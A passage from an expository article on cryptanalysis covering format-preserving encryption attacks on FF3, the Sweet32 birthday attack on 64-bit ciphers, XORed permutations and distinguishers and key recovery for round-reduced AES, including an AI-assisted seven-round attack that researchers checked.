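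Both methods also take a tweak, a second input that need not be secret and that selects a different permutation under the same key. Dworkin and Mouha (2025) illustrate its use in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a draft revision of the standard, with a company that stores 100 million card numbers and encrypts only the middle six digits of each. About 100 cards will share any given six digits. With a single tweak, those cards would all have the same ciphertext, and anyone who learned the six digits of one would know them for the other 99. If each card's other ten digits serve as the tweak, the ciphertexts will almost certainly differ.

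Replacing 2^n with N turns the Luby–Rackoff bound into q²/N, which exceeds 1 from the 32nd query when N is 1000. Patarin's stronger results stop applying somewhere below 1000 queries, although a single tweak allows a million different inputs. By the counting argument, 4,000 answers contain enough information to determine all eight of FF3's round tables. The strength of AES doesn't matter, because the attacker can ignore the AES key and try to recover the tables, which have only 1000 entries each.

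With three rounds, an attacker can easily recover nearly all of the round-function tables. In the equations above, with addition in place of ⊕, T − L = f₁(R) + f₃(S). The attacker knows L, R, S and T for each message it has seen encrypted, so each message links one entry of f₁ to one entry of f₃. Durak and Vaudenay's method sets one entry of f₁ arbitrarily, which is harmless because constant shifts in the other tables can compensate. Every message with that R then gives an entry of f₃, each of those gives further entries of f₁, and the process repeats. About N · ln N messages are enough to link nearly all the entries. For six digits that is about 6,900 messages, or 0.7 per cent of all inputs, and the attacker does not have to choose any of them. The middle table then follows directly.

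Such attacks need more queries as rounds are added, but each round adds little on a small domain. Beyne, in *Linear Cryptanalysis of FF3-1 and FEA*, cites a distinguisher of Patarin's that needs on the order of N^(r−4) queries against r rounds, where N is the number of values each half can take. The queries are spread over several tweaks when one tweak doesn't have enough inputs. Each extra round multiplies the number of queries by N, which is about four billion for the 32-bit halves of DES but only ten for a two-digit string, the shortest that the 2016 standard allowed. Dworkin and Mouha suggest that the fundamental problem is that an attacker may plausibly obtain a significant fraction of all possible inputs and their encryptions, which is infeasible for 128-bit blocks.

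### Swapping the halves of FF3

FF3 also had its own flaw, which Durak and Vaudenay found in 2017. Its eight rounds are numbered 0 to 7. In each round, AES encrypts one half of the data together with one half of the tweak, after the round number is XORed (⊕) into that half of the tweak. If a second tweak is the first with 4 XORed into each half, then rounds 0 to 3 under the second tweak are the same functions as rounds 4 to 7 under the first, and vice versa, because 0 ⊕ 4 = 4, 1 ⊕ 4 = 5 and so on. Encryption is therefore g(f(x)) under the first tweak and f(g(x)) under the second, where f is the first four rounds under the first tweak and g is the last four.

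The attacker picks a starting value x and encrypts it repeatedly under the first tweak, using each output as the next input. It builds a second chain the same way from a starting value y under the second tweak. If y happens to equal f(x), the next value in the second chain is f(g(y)) = f(g(f(x))), which is f applied to the next value in the first chain. The same relation holds for the whole length of the chains, so a single coincidence gives the attacker thousands of input-output pairs for f, which has only four rounds. The chains also give input-output pairs for g. From these pairs, the attacker reconstructs the tables and can encrypt or decrypt anything under either tweak, though it never learns the AES key.

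This attack is consistent with Luby and Rackoff's theorem, which covers only a querier who sees a single arrangement of the round functions. Under one tweak, the eight round functions behave like independent ones, but the second tweak reuses them in another order. Durak and Vaudenay stress that the attack works even if a perfect PRF replaces AES.

The attacker cannot see which pair of starting points is aligned, so it has to try them. Durak and Vaudenay ran a table-recovery procedure of about N³ steps on each of about N² possible alignments, which for six digits takes about 2^50 operations in total. Hoang and colleagues first put each alignment through a quick test, a refinement of the four-round distinguisher that counts matching differences in the left halves. It lets through at most about one false alignment in N. They also found a faster way to recover the tables, and reduced the total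 for six digits to about 2^30 operations. Amon, Dunkelman and colleagues reduced the work further in *Three Third Generation Attacks on the Format Preserving Encryption Scheme FF3*.

The second and third columns omit constant and logarithmic factors. The last two columns give the results for N = 512, where a tweak has 262,144 possible inputs.

| Attack on FF3 | Chosen inputs | Time | Operations at N = 512 | Success rate at N = 512 |
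|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durak and Vaudenay | N^(11/6) | N^5 | 2^45 | 77% |
| Hoang and colleagues | N^(11/6) | N^(17/6) | 2^26 | 33% |
| Amon and colleagues | N^(3/2) | N^(5/2) | 2^23 | 69% |

At this size, the newer attack saves fewer queries than the exponents suggest. Amon and colleagues used 161,676 queries at N = 512, compared with 165,140 for the previous attack. Both are a little under a third of the inputs available under the two tweaks. Hoang and colleagues conceded that it is unclear how an attacker could get a real system to encrypt so many chosen values, each depending on the last answer. Someone with only a stolen database could not mount this attack, but it is a concern for a company whose encryption service answers anyone inside its network.

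NIST's 2019 draft revision repaired the cipher by shortening the tweak from 64 to 56 bits, so that the bits that receive the round number are always zero. No two permitted tweaks can then exchange the two halves of the cipher. NIST called the revised cipher FF3-1.

### Attacks that survive the repair

Other attacks rely only on the small size of the halves. Mihir Bellare, Viet Tung Hoang and Stefano Tessaro published the first against the two standards in 2016, and Amon and colleagues describe how it works on FF3. The attacker wants to read a secret message and knows another message with the same right half. It collects encryptions of both under many tweaks. In four of the eight rounds, the difference between the two left halves does not change. In each of the other four, it survives if the round function gives the same output for two different inputs, which has probability 1/N, where N is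 the number of possible values for each half. The original difference therefore appears in the output with a probability about N^−4 higher than the chance rate of about N^−2. Detecting this excess takes on the order of N^6 tweaks. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10^18 tweaks for six-digit messages and a million for two-digit messages.

Hoang, Tessaro and Trieu (2018), in *The Curse of Small Domains*, improved on this with attacks that don't require the known messages to have any special relation to the secret one. NIST's 2016 standard required at least 100 possible inputs and only recommended a million. In response to these attacks, NIST's 2019 draft made a million the minimum for both methods.

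Beyne showed in 2021 that a domain of a million values was not enough to make FF3-1 secure. The attack exploits correlations, which are statistical links between the input and output of a function. A random function on a huge set has almost none, but on a set of 1000 inputs, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√1000, or 3 per cent. These correlations would average out if changing the tweak replaced every round function, but FF3-1 uses one half of the tweak in the even-numbered rounds and the other half in the odd-numbered ones. If an attacker fixes one half and varies the other, half of the rounds apply the same small functions in every query, and their correlations add up to a detectable pattern in the ciphertexts.

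For six digits, Beyne's distinguisher reaches an advantage of at least 0.1 with 2^23 encryptions, about eight million, and 0.6 with 2^26. Patarin's general distinguisher would need on the order of 10^12 encryptions. Beyne's needs only encryptions of a single unknown message under suitable tweaks. To recover the left half of a secret message, the attacker also needs encryptions of a known message with the same right half, and about 2^24 queries for an advantage of 0.1. Beyne ran each attack many times to confirm these figures.

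The attack does not work on FF1 because FF1 feeds the whole tweak into every round, so changing the tweak changes all ten round functions. According to Dworkin and Mouha, the published attacks would need at least 2^77 encryptions to recover a single message from FF1 with a million possible inputs. This figure is not a proven lower bound, because the theorems on Feistel networks guarantee security only against far fewer encryptions when N is 1000.

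NIST dropped FF3 after Beyne's result. The second draft of the revised standard, which Dworkin and Mouha released on 3 February 2025, specifies neither FF3 nor FF3-1. It keeps FF1 and requires at least a million possible inputs. NIST had already dropped another candidate, FF2, from an early draft after the National Security Agency advised that it fell short of the expected 128-bit security. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025) noted that this leaves one approved method and asked NIST to hold a competition for new ones. The comment period closed in April 2025, but a year later the draft was still not final, and NIST's website still listed the 2016 edition, which includes FF3, as the standard in force.

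## Triple DES and the birthday bound on 64-bit blocks

Luby and Rackoff's proof compares a Feistel network with a random function. Comparing it with a random permutation instead adds only a small term to the bound. That term also limits how much data a block cipher can safely encrypt under one key. With the 64-bit blocks of DES and its successor Triple DES, an attacker can reach this limit in an hour or two.

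### The switching lemma

A random permutation never gives the same output for two different inputs. A random function sometimes does, and this is the only difference that a querier can observe. According to the switching lemma, a querier that makes q queries on n-bit blocks can tell the two apart with advantage at most

q(q − 1)/2^(n+1)

even if it has unlimited computing time.

To prove this, suppose that the querier never repeats a query. For each query, the referee draws a random n-bit string and returns it if it is new. If the string matches an earlier answer, the referee raises a flag. It then returns the string if it is playing a random function, or returns a new draw from the unused strings if it is playing a random permutation. Given the same draws, the querier makes the same queries and gets the same answers in both games until the flag is raised. Its final output can differ only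 if the flag is raised, so its advantage is at most the probability that this happens. The i-th draw matches one of the i − 1 earlier answers with probability at most (i − 1)/2^n, and adding these up over q queries gives the bound.

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway found a flaw in a shorter argument that cryptographers had long used. According to that argument, if a random function happens to produce no repeat, its answers look exactly like those of a random permutation, so a querier outputs "permutation" equally often in both cases. This last step can fail for adaptive queriers, because they can use the answers to decide when to stop.

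The problem appears even for functions from one bit to one bit. Suppose a querier requests the output at 0 and, if the answer is 0, stops and outputs "permutation". Otherwise it requests the output at 1, and outputs "permutation" only if that answer is 1. With a random permutation, it outputs "permutation" half the time. With a random function, it gets no repeated answer in three quarters of all runs, and it outputs "permutation" in two thirds of those. The shorter argument fails because it requires the one half and the two thirds to be equal. They differ because a querier that stops early can avoid later repeats. The lemma is still true, since the argument with the flag proves it for every querier. The shorter argument also works if the querier always makes all q queries.

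### How much data reaches the bound

A simple distinguisher comes close to the bound. It queries q different inputs and returns "function" if any output repeats and "permutation" otherwise. Its advantage is the probability that a random function repeats an output, which is about 1 − e^(−q²/2^(n+1)). It needs no adaptive queries and only has to store and sort the outputs.

| Block length | Blocks | Data | Probability of a repeat |
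|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2^20 | 8.4 MB | 1 in 34 million |
| 64 bits | 2^32 | 34 GB | 0.39 |
| 64 bits | 2^34 | 137 GB | 0.9997 |
| 128 bits | 2^32 | 69 GB | 2^−65 |
| 128 bits | 2^64 | 295 exabytes | 0.39 |

This does not count as a break of the cipher, since a block cipher is supposed to be a permutation. The querier learns nothing about the key. The problem is that most modes of operation, which encrypt long messages using a cipher that handles one block at a time, have security proofs only up to about 2^(n/2) blocks.

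In counter mode, the sender encrypts a series of counter values and XORs the results with the message blocks. This would be secure up to about 2^n blocks if the cipher were a PRF. But the cipher is a permutation, so its outputs never repeat under the same key, and the ciphertext of a long file of zeros has no repeated block. An attacker who knows part of a message can work out the cipher's outputs there, and each one rules out a possible value for every secret block. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, note that recovering plaintext this way takes much more work than the corresponding attack on cipher block chaining (CBC), an older mode that was still widely used.

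### A collision in chained encryption

In CBC, the sender XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

cᵢ = E(mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

The inputs to the cipher are then close to random, so they sometimes repeat, and the outputs repeat with them. Suppose an eavesdropper notices that two ciphertext blocks cᵢ and cⱼ are equal. Since E is a permutation, its inputs must have been equal too, so

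mᵢ ⊕ mⱼ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cⱼ₋₁

Both values on the right are visible in the traffic. With four-bit blocks, if the preceding ciphertext blocks are 0110 and 1011, the two message blocks differ by 1101. An eavesdropper who knows that one of them is 0001 can work out that the other is 1100.

Researchers had known about this attack for years, but practitioners often dismissed it because it requires some known plaintext and reveals only a few bits in a large stream of data. With the attack now known as Sweet32, Bhargavan and Leurent showed that a web browser can supply both the known plaintext and the volume of data.

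After a user logs in to a website, the browser attaches a secret to every request, either a session cookie or an encoded username and password. The attacker lures the user to a page with a malicious script, which makes the browser send millions of requests to the target site. The attacker records the encrypted traffic and can choose or predict nearly everything in each request except the secret. When a ciphertext block that covers part of the secret matches one that covers known text, the attacker can use the equation above to compute that part.

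Bhargavan and Leurent tried this on two ciphers with 64-bit blocks, Triple DES and Blowfish. Triple DES applies DES three times under separate keys, which makes key search much harder but leaves the block length unchanged. Blowfish was the default cipher of OpenVPN, a popular program for encrypted network tunnels.

| | Blowfish in OpenVPN | Triple DES in HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | about 2,900 | about 1,500 |
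| First collision | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time for the full attack | 18.6 hours | 30.5 hours |
| Traffic recorded | 705 GB | 610 GB |
| Recovered | 16-byte login token | 16-byte session cookie |

Both runs were somewhat lucky, since the calculations predicted 785 GB of traffic and run times of 19 and 38 hours. Most collisions are useless because they link two blocks that the attacker already knows. Only two of the 512 blocks in each request held the secret, so a given secret block took part in about one collision in 256. Using 512-byte requests instead of 4 kB ones would have reduced the traffic needed to 280 GB, but it would have taken nearly three times as many requests, and the request rate limited the attack.

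An attacker who captures more traffic needs very little known plaintext. Each collision links two positions in the request, and once enough positions are linked, a single known block reveals the other blocks linked to it. After 65 hours and 1.3 TB of traffic, Bhargavan and Leurent could recover 492 of 510 blocks from one known block.

The attack needs a connection that uses a 64-bit cipher and stays open for a long time under one key. About 87 per cent of HTTPS servers supported Triple DES in 2016, but only 1 to 2 per cent of connections used it. Of 11,483 servers at popular sites, 72 both chose Triple DES with a modern browser and accepted at least 800,000 requests on one connection. Bhargavan and Leurent therefore estimated that 0.6 per cent of HTTPS connections to popular sites were vulnerable, along with most OpenVPN connections.

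### Changing keys and retiring Triple DES

The expected number of collisions grows with the square of the traffic under one key, so changing keys often is an effective defence if it happens well before 2^(n/2) blocks. In one of its modes, OpenVPN changed keys every hour, by which time the test setup had sent slightly more than 2^32 blocks. About half of the hours would still produce a collision, so an attacker who needs about 384 collisions would finish in 32 days. The International Organization for Standardization described up to 2^(n/2) blocks as safe in its guidance, which Bhargavan and Leurent call incorrect. By their calculation, changing keys after every megabyte would let two computers exchange a petabyte before collisions became a serious risk.

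NIST's limit for Triple DES was also too high. Since 2012 it had allowed 2^32 blocks under one set of three keys, which gives a 0.39 chance of a collision. NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) cited the Sweet32 experiments, announced a plan to cut the limit to 2^20 blocks, or 8.4 MB, and urged users to move to AES as soon as possible. The new limit appeared that November in a revised standard, Barker and Mouha's *Recommendation for the Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA) Block Cipher* (2017).

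NIST later disallowed encryption with Triple DES after 31 December 2023. It withdrew the standard the next day, as NIST (2023) had announced six months earlier, but still permits decryption of existing data. Barker and Roginsky (2024) keep both rules in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft of NIST's wider guidance. They advise that applications by default treat data decrypted under such exceptions as no more confidential or trustworthy than unprotected data. Retiring the cipher cannot protect traffic that an eavesdropper may have recorded years ago.

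### Wider blocks

AES has 128-bit blocks, so its birthday bound is 2^64 blocks, far more than any single user encrypts. But the chance of a repeat at that bound is 0.39, and designers want a much smaller risk. At 2^48 blocks, or 4.5 petabytes, the chance is 2^−33, and large data centres can plausibly handle that much data.

Ayalneh, Hlayhel and colleagues (2026) describe how to get around the limit by using a cipher with wider blocks or by basing the mode of operation on a PRF. NIST is working on wider blocks. Its *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2024) proposed to standardise a version of Rijndael, the cipher family that includes AES, with 256-bit blocks and a 256-bit key. The birthday bound for that version is at 2^128 blocks, far more than anyone could encrypt in practice.

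*Our comments on Rijndael-256-256 and similar ciphers*, a post in an online discussion of the proposal, argues that it is unwise to standardise the wide version as its designers described it 25 years ago. In studying the 128-bit version intensively, cryptanalysts have developed better techniques. The post also objects that processors' built-in AES instructions shuffle bytes in a pattern meant for 128-bit blocks, which software for the wider cipher would have to undo each time.

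NIST has kept to its plan. In a January talk, *Advances in NIST Symmetric-Key Standards*, Sönmez Turan (2026) said that a revision of the AES standard would include the wide version alongside the existing ones. In June, NIST asked for comments on a matching version of GCM, a widely used mode that encrypts messages and detects tampering (*Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). This version would give each message a 192-bit starting value. If these values are random and a key handles at most 2^64 messages, the birthday calculation puts the chance of a repeat below 2^−64. The comment period closed on 31 July, before NIST had written a draft of the revised mode.

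For users who stay with AES, NIST has also proposed a mode that would handle large volumes of data and remain secure beyond the birthday bound.

### XORing two permutations

Luby and Rackoff built a permutation from PRFs. The converse problem is to build a PRF from block ciphers without inheriting their birthday bound. One solution is to encrypt the same input with two ciphers under independent keys and XOR the results:

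F(x) = E₁(x) ⊕ E₂(x)

Outputs of F can repeat, because two different pairs of strings can have the same XOR. The querier also never sees E₁(x) or E₂(x) separately. Both terms have to be secret, because if F(x) were E(x) ⊕ x, a querier could XOR x into each answer, recover E(x), and look for repeats as before.

To see how close F comes to a random function, replace the two ciphers with random permutations and write N for 2^n. After i queries, each permutation has used i of its N possible outputs. The next answer is a given string y if the first permutation outputs some unused string a and the second outputs a ⊕ y, which must also be unused. The first requirement excludes i values of a, and so does the second. If s values fall under both exclusions, N − 2i + s remain, out of (N − i)² possible pairs of outputs. On average s is i²/N, and with that value the probability of y is

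(N − 2i + i²/N)/(N − i)² = 1/N

exactly as for a random function. A querier can only exploit the random variation of s around its average, which is typically no more than about i/√N. Adding up the effect of this variation over q queries gives

advantage ≤ q²/2^(1.5n+1)

as long as q is at most a quarter of 2^n. For 2^32 queries on 64-bit blocks, the bound is 2^−33, or about one in nine billion, whereas a single permutation gives itself away with probability 0.39. With real ciphers, the bound also includes the advantage with which an attacker can tell each cipher from a random permutation.

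This bound becomes useless near 2^48 queries when n is 64, but sharper proofs cover any number of queries well below 2^n. No proof can cover all 2^n queries, because the XOR of all 2^n outputs is always zero for F but is zero with probability only 2^−n for a random function. The outputs of F XOR to zero because a permutation outputs every n-bit string exactly once, and the XOR of all n-bit strings is zero.

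One key is enough if the designer shortens the input x by one bit and XORs the encryptions of 0x and 1x (x with a 0 or a 1 in front). The output is then never all zeros, because the cipher gives different results for the two inputs, but a querier would need on the order of 2^n queries to notice. Either version takes two cipher calls per block. The encryption mode CENC, which Bhargavan and Leurent suggest for systems that cannot stop using 64-bit ciphers, needs fewer calls per block because it XORs one cipher output with each of several others.

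## AES cut to seven rounds: statistical distinguishers and their cost

The security bound for XORed permutations, like the bound for every mode of operation, includes a term for how well an attacker can tell the cipher from a random permutation. For AES, nobody can prove that this term is small. Luby and Rackoff's theorem applies to ciphers with a PRF inside each round, but a round of AES is a short public calculation followed by the addition of key bits. Nobody has proved that breaking AES would also solve another problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.

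AES is therefore only conjectured to be a pseudorandom permutation, and the evidence is that cryptographers have tried to refute the conjecture since 1998 and failed. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) calls the robustness of such ciphers empirical and says that most of the thousands of hours spent attacking them were unsuccessful and so led to no publication.

Cryptanalysts learn more by attacking versions of a cipher with fewer rounds, because they can learn little from a failed attack on the full cipher about how close it came to working. AES-128, which has a 128-bit key, applies nearly the same round ten times, so versions with three or seven rounds are easy to define. Cryptanalysts look for the longest version they can break faster than by trying every key, and treat the remaining rounds as a safety margin.

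### One round in four steps

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square with four rows and four columns. It XORs a first round key into the square, and then each round does the following:

1. SubBytes replaces every byte using the S-box, a fixed public table with 256 entries.
2. ShiftRows rotates the four rows by zero, one, two and three places, which sends the four bytes of each column to four different columns.
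3. MixColumns multiplies each column by a fixed matrix, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones.
4. AddRoundKey XORs in a 128-bit round key computed from the main key.

The last round leaves out MixColumns. If a querier changes one input byte, four bytes differ after one round and all 16 after two.

The S-box is the only nonlinear step in AES. Without it, every output bit would be an XOR of input bits and key bits, and XORing the outputs of a few queries would cancel the key, as it does for K ⊕ x.

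### Differences and correlations

A differential distinguisher queries pairs of inputs with a fixed XOR difference and checks for a particular difference between the outputs. For a random permutation, this output difference appears with probability about 2^−128. If it appears with a much larger probability p for the cipher, 2/p pairs are enough to see it at least once with probability 86 per cent, while a random permutation will almost never produce it. The round keys cancel when the two texts are XORed, so adding them doesn't change the difference.

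The AES S-box turns a given nonzero input difference into a given output difference for at most 4 of its 256 inputs, so each S-box with a nonzero difference multiplies the probability by 2^−6 or less. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, proved that any pattern of differences across four rounds involves at least 25 such S-boxes. One pattern reaches this minimum with 1, 4, 16 and 4 of them in successive rounds. If the rounds behave independently, as is usually assumed, no single four-round pattern has a probability above 2^−150, and only 2^127 pairs with a given difference exist.

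A linear distinguisher XORs chosen input and output bits. The result is 0 about half the time for a random permutation, but for the cipher it may be 0 with probability (1 + c)/2, where c is called the correlation.

The test scores each query +1 if the result is 0 and −1 if it is 1, then adds up N scores. The total is around zero for a random permutation and around cN for the cipher, with a standard deviation of about √N in both cases. The two can be told apart once cN is several times √N, which takes several times 1/c² samples.

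With N = 16/c², for example, the cipher's average total is four standard deviations from zero. Suppose a distinguisher outputs "keyed" whenever the total is more than two standard deviations from zero. It then outputs "keyed" in 98 per cent of runs with the cipher and 5 per cent of runs with a random permutation. For c = 2^−10 this takes 2^24 queries, or about 17 million. A cleverer test on the same bits would not help much, since its advantage is at most about |c|√N/2. With N = 1/(100c²), this bound is 5 per cent.

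The largest correlation c across one AES S-box is 1/8. Over 25 S-boxes, c shrinks to 2^−75, so 1/c² is 2^150, again more than the number of possible inputs. Adding up the effects of many patterns can increase the correlation only slightly. The best linear distinguisher listed in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026) covers four rounds and needs 2^125.6 inputs, about a fifth of the total.

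### 256 inputs whose outputs XOR to zero

Integral distinguishers cover more rounds by using sets of related inputs. For three rounds, the querier fixes 15 of the 16 input bytes and varies the other over all 256 values.

- In round 1, the S-box merely reorders the 256 values. MixColumns spreads the changing byte over its column, and each of the four bytes there takes every value once.
- In round 2, ShiftRows sends these four bytes to different columns, and MixColumns spreads each of them over its new column. Now all 16 bytes take every value once.
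- In round 3, the S-boxes reorder the values again, so the 256 values at each position XOR to zero. MixColumns is linear and keeps these sums at zero. The round key cancels because it enters each sum 256 times.

The 256 outputs therefore XOR to an all-zero block whatever the key is. A random permutation gives this result with probability about 2^−128.

A fourth round of S-boxes destroys the pattern, because after three rounds the values at a position can repeat. But the querier can add a round at the beginning by running through all 2^32 combinations of the four input bytes that end up in a single column after round 1. That column then takes all 2^32 values, which split into 2^24 sets of the kind just described, and each set XORs to zero three rounds later. This requires 69 GB of chosen plaintext.

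An attacker who wants the key can add a round at the end instead. If the fourth round is the last, it has no MixColumns, so the attacker can guess one byte of the final round key, undo the S-box at that position for all 256 outputs, and check whether the results XOR to zero. A wrong guess passes with probability about 1/256, so a second set of inputs removes nearly all wrong guesses. A distinguisher for a few rounds often leads to a key-recovery attack on a longer version in this way.

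Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* builds on a related observation by Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk. The querier uses the same 256 inputs but records, in order, the 256 values of one output byte after four rounds. Of the 2^2048 sequences of 256 bytes, AES can produce at most 2^200, because the key and the 15 fixed bytes influence the sequence only through 25 bytes: four constants in the changing column after round 1, one at each of the 16 positions after round 2, four after round 3 and one at the end.

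The sequence from a random permutation is on the list of 2^200 sequences with a probability of about 2^−1848. So 256 answers are enough for a querier with unlimited time, but building the list would take far longer than trying all 2^128 keys. Later attacks depend on shortening the list.

### Five and six rounds

The least demanding five-round distinguishers are practical. In *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES*, Yan, Tan and Qi (2026) found a relation between pairs of inputs that holds with probability 2^−22, and used it to reduce the data required to a few gigabytes, or less with adaptive queries. With a sixth round, the data requirement becomes impractically large, according to figures from Sun and colleagues.

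| Rounds | Inputs needed | Volume in bytes | How the querier gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^27.2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | chosen in advance |
| 5 | 2^23.32 | 1.7 × 10^8 | chosen adaptively |
| 6 | 2^88.2 | 5.7 × 10^27 | chosen in advance |
| 6 | 2^76.6 | 1.8 × 10^24 | chosen adaptively, with inverse queries |
| 6 | 2^106.8 | 2.3 × 10^33 | random |

The six-round test with 2^88.2 inputs uses mixture differentials. The querier takes one pair of inputs and makes a second pair by swapping the four bytes that feed a single column between the two texts. After the first round, the two pairs contain the same columns, with that one column swapped. At every position, the S-boxes of round 2 then receive the same two bytes from each pair, so the two pairs have the same difference after two rounds. Over six rounds, the two pairs show the required output differences with probability 2^−176, compared with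 2^−188 for a random permutation.

The test that uses inverse queries is called a boomerang. The querier encrypts a pair of inputs, changes both outputs by the same amount, asks for the inputs that produce the changed outputs, and looks for a telltale difference between those two inputs.

An eavesdropper who sees only random inputs needs more of them than an attacker who can choose inputs. The attacker can get a pair with a given difference in two queries, but among random 128-bit inputs such a pair becomes likely only after about 2^64.5 of them. Sun and colleagues calculated how many more inputs several kinds of attack need when the inputs are random. One key-recovery attack on seven rounds, which eliminates keys that would imply an impossible difference, needs 2^104.9 chosen inputs. Their version for random inputs needs 2^116.5, about 3,000 times as many.

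Two papers posted in May 2026 extended distinguishers to seven rounds. Yan and colleagues reported one that needs fewer than all possible inputs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES*, look for groups of four texts that satisfy several difference conditions at once. Such groups occur with probability 2^−250.4 in AES and 2^−253.4 in a random permutation, so they are eight times as likely in AES. Detecting this difference takes 2^126.2 inputs, or 29 per cent of all possible blocks, and succeeds about 78 per cent of the time. Key-recovery attacks also distinguish seven-round AES from a random permutation, with far fewer inputs, but this distinguisher is of interest because it relies only on the structure of the round and doesn't guess any part of the key.

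### Training a network to find the pattern

Cryptanalysts found all these patterns by analysing the ciphers. In 2019, Aron Gohr instead trained a neural network to find one in Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks and 22 rounds. From millions of pairs of outputs, the network learned to distinguish pairs whose inputs had a fixed difference from pairs whose inputs were unrelated. With seven rounds, it classified 61.6 per cent of pairs correctly, an advantage of 0.23. A test based on the complete distribution of output differences classified 59.1 per cent correctly, so the network was using information besides the difference. Gohr then used such networks to recover keys from 11 rounds with about 2^38 operations, down from 2^46.

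Adrien Benamira and colleagues explained most of the gap in 2021. The network had learned to infer likely differences one and two rounds before the output, and a program without a neural network could do this about as accurately. In 2022, other researchers combined trained networks with classical differentials and reached 13 rounds of Speck32/64. None of the leading AES distinguishers that Sun and colleagues listed in August 2026 is a trained network. In July 2026, however, a language model improved an attack on AES by algebra.

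### One fewer byte to guess at seven rounds

The model started from a 2013 attack by Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean, which recovers the key of seven-round AES-128 from 2^105 chosen inputs in the time of 2^99 encryptions. The attacker treats four of the rounds as a core, with one round before it and two after, and prepares a table of the sequences that the core can produce. The attacker then guesses enough bytes of the outer round keys to compute the sequence from real outputs, and checks whether it is in the table, as it will be if the guess is right.

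A table of 2^200 sequences would be useless against a 128-bit key. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir shortened it in 2010 by searching for a pair of inputs that follows the 1–4–16–4 pattern of differences. For such a pair, the 16 bytes in the middle of the core can take only 2^64 values instead of 2^128. They also stored each sequence without its order. One unknown key byte before the core affects only the order, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. Derbez and colleagues reduced the table further, to 2^88 entries in the version that uses 2^105 inputs.

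In that version, about 2^72 pairs are candidates for the one that follows the pattern. For each candidate, the attacker tries 2^16 combinations of outer key bytes, and for each combination, all 256 values of one byte, κ, in the second-to-last round key. This makes 2^96 lookups, each of which takes as much computation as eight encryptions.

The new attack avoids guessing κ. It uses the algebraic formula behind the S-box, which treats bytes as elements of a field with 256 elements, where addition is XOR. The S-box takes the reciprocal of a byte, applies a linear map L and adds a constant:

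S(t) = L(1/t) ⊕ 99

Let a₀, a₁, …, a₂₅₅ be the values of the byte at the end of the core. The attacker can compute vᵢ = S(aᵢ) ⊕ κ for each of them. XORing v₀ with vᵢ cancels both κ and the constant, and undoing L leaves

1/a₀ ⊕ 1/aᵢ = dᵢ/(a₀aᵢ), where dᵢ = a₀ ⊕ aᵢ

The table is built from the differences dᵢ. Taking the reciprocal and writing s for a₀ gives

gᵢ = s²/dᵢ ⊕ s

The attacker can compute every gᵢ from the outputs and every 1/dᵢ from the table. The two lists differ only in that one has been multiplied by s² and shifted by s, where s is an unknown byte that is the same for all 255 entries.

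The remaining step is to find a fingerprint that does not change when someone multiplies, shifts or reorders a list. XORing two entries removes the shift, and dividing one such XOR by another removes the multiplier. Nasr and Carlini's first fingerprint also removes the order by summing powers of the XORs over all pairs before dividing. Their second puts each list into a standard form before the lists are compared, much as one might move and enlarge two drawings to match in position and size.

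Either way, the number of lookups falls from 2^96 to 2^88. Calculating the first fingerprint directly would take about 2^19 operations per lookup and cancel the gain, so most of the remaining work went into speeding up that calculation. Nasr and Carlini count 160 table accesses as one encryption. On the simplest count, the attack takes as long as 2^91.4 encryptions. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to 2^89.3. This makes the attack about 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

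The same method can't remove a second guess, because every other key byte reaches the core through MixColumns, which mixes it with three others. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen inputs, all encrypted under one key. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a blog post explaining the result, sending that much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini also describe a version that balances data, time and memory. The largest of the three is 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the best balance in 2013, an improvement by a factor of six or seven.

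### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic language model, produced the idea, the optimisations and the arguments for correctness. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), early runs ended with messages saying there was "nothing easy to find" in AES. A researcher told the model several times to keep to the target and look for something worth publishing. The model reached the main idea after three days and the final attack a few days later, at a cost of about $100,000. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the attack.

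Nasr and Carlini tested the parts of the attack separately. They tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes on real AES rounds, and only the correct value produced a matching fingerprint. They also ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried.

At full size, Nasr and Carlini recovered 50 out of 50 keys from seven-round AES, with two shortcuts. They used the known key to pick the right pair of inputs, and they built only the table entry that should match and some decoys. These runs show that a correct guess leads to the key, but Nasr and Carlini had to estimate from samples how often wrong guesses would match an entry in the full table. A proof checked in Lean bounds false matches for the complete fingerprint of a random list, but the table stores only 13 bytes of each fingerprint. The estimate also assumes, as earlier attacks did, that wrong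 guesses produce random-looking lists.

They also timed the inner steps of both attacks. The new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster than that attack with their own optimisations added.

Other researchers arrived at the same algebra. On 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, the Cryptology ePrint Archive received Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*. The cross-ratio of four bytes a, b, c and d is

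(a ⊕ c)(b ⊕ d) / ((a ⊕ d)(b ⊕ c))

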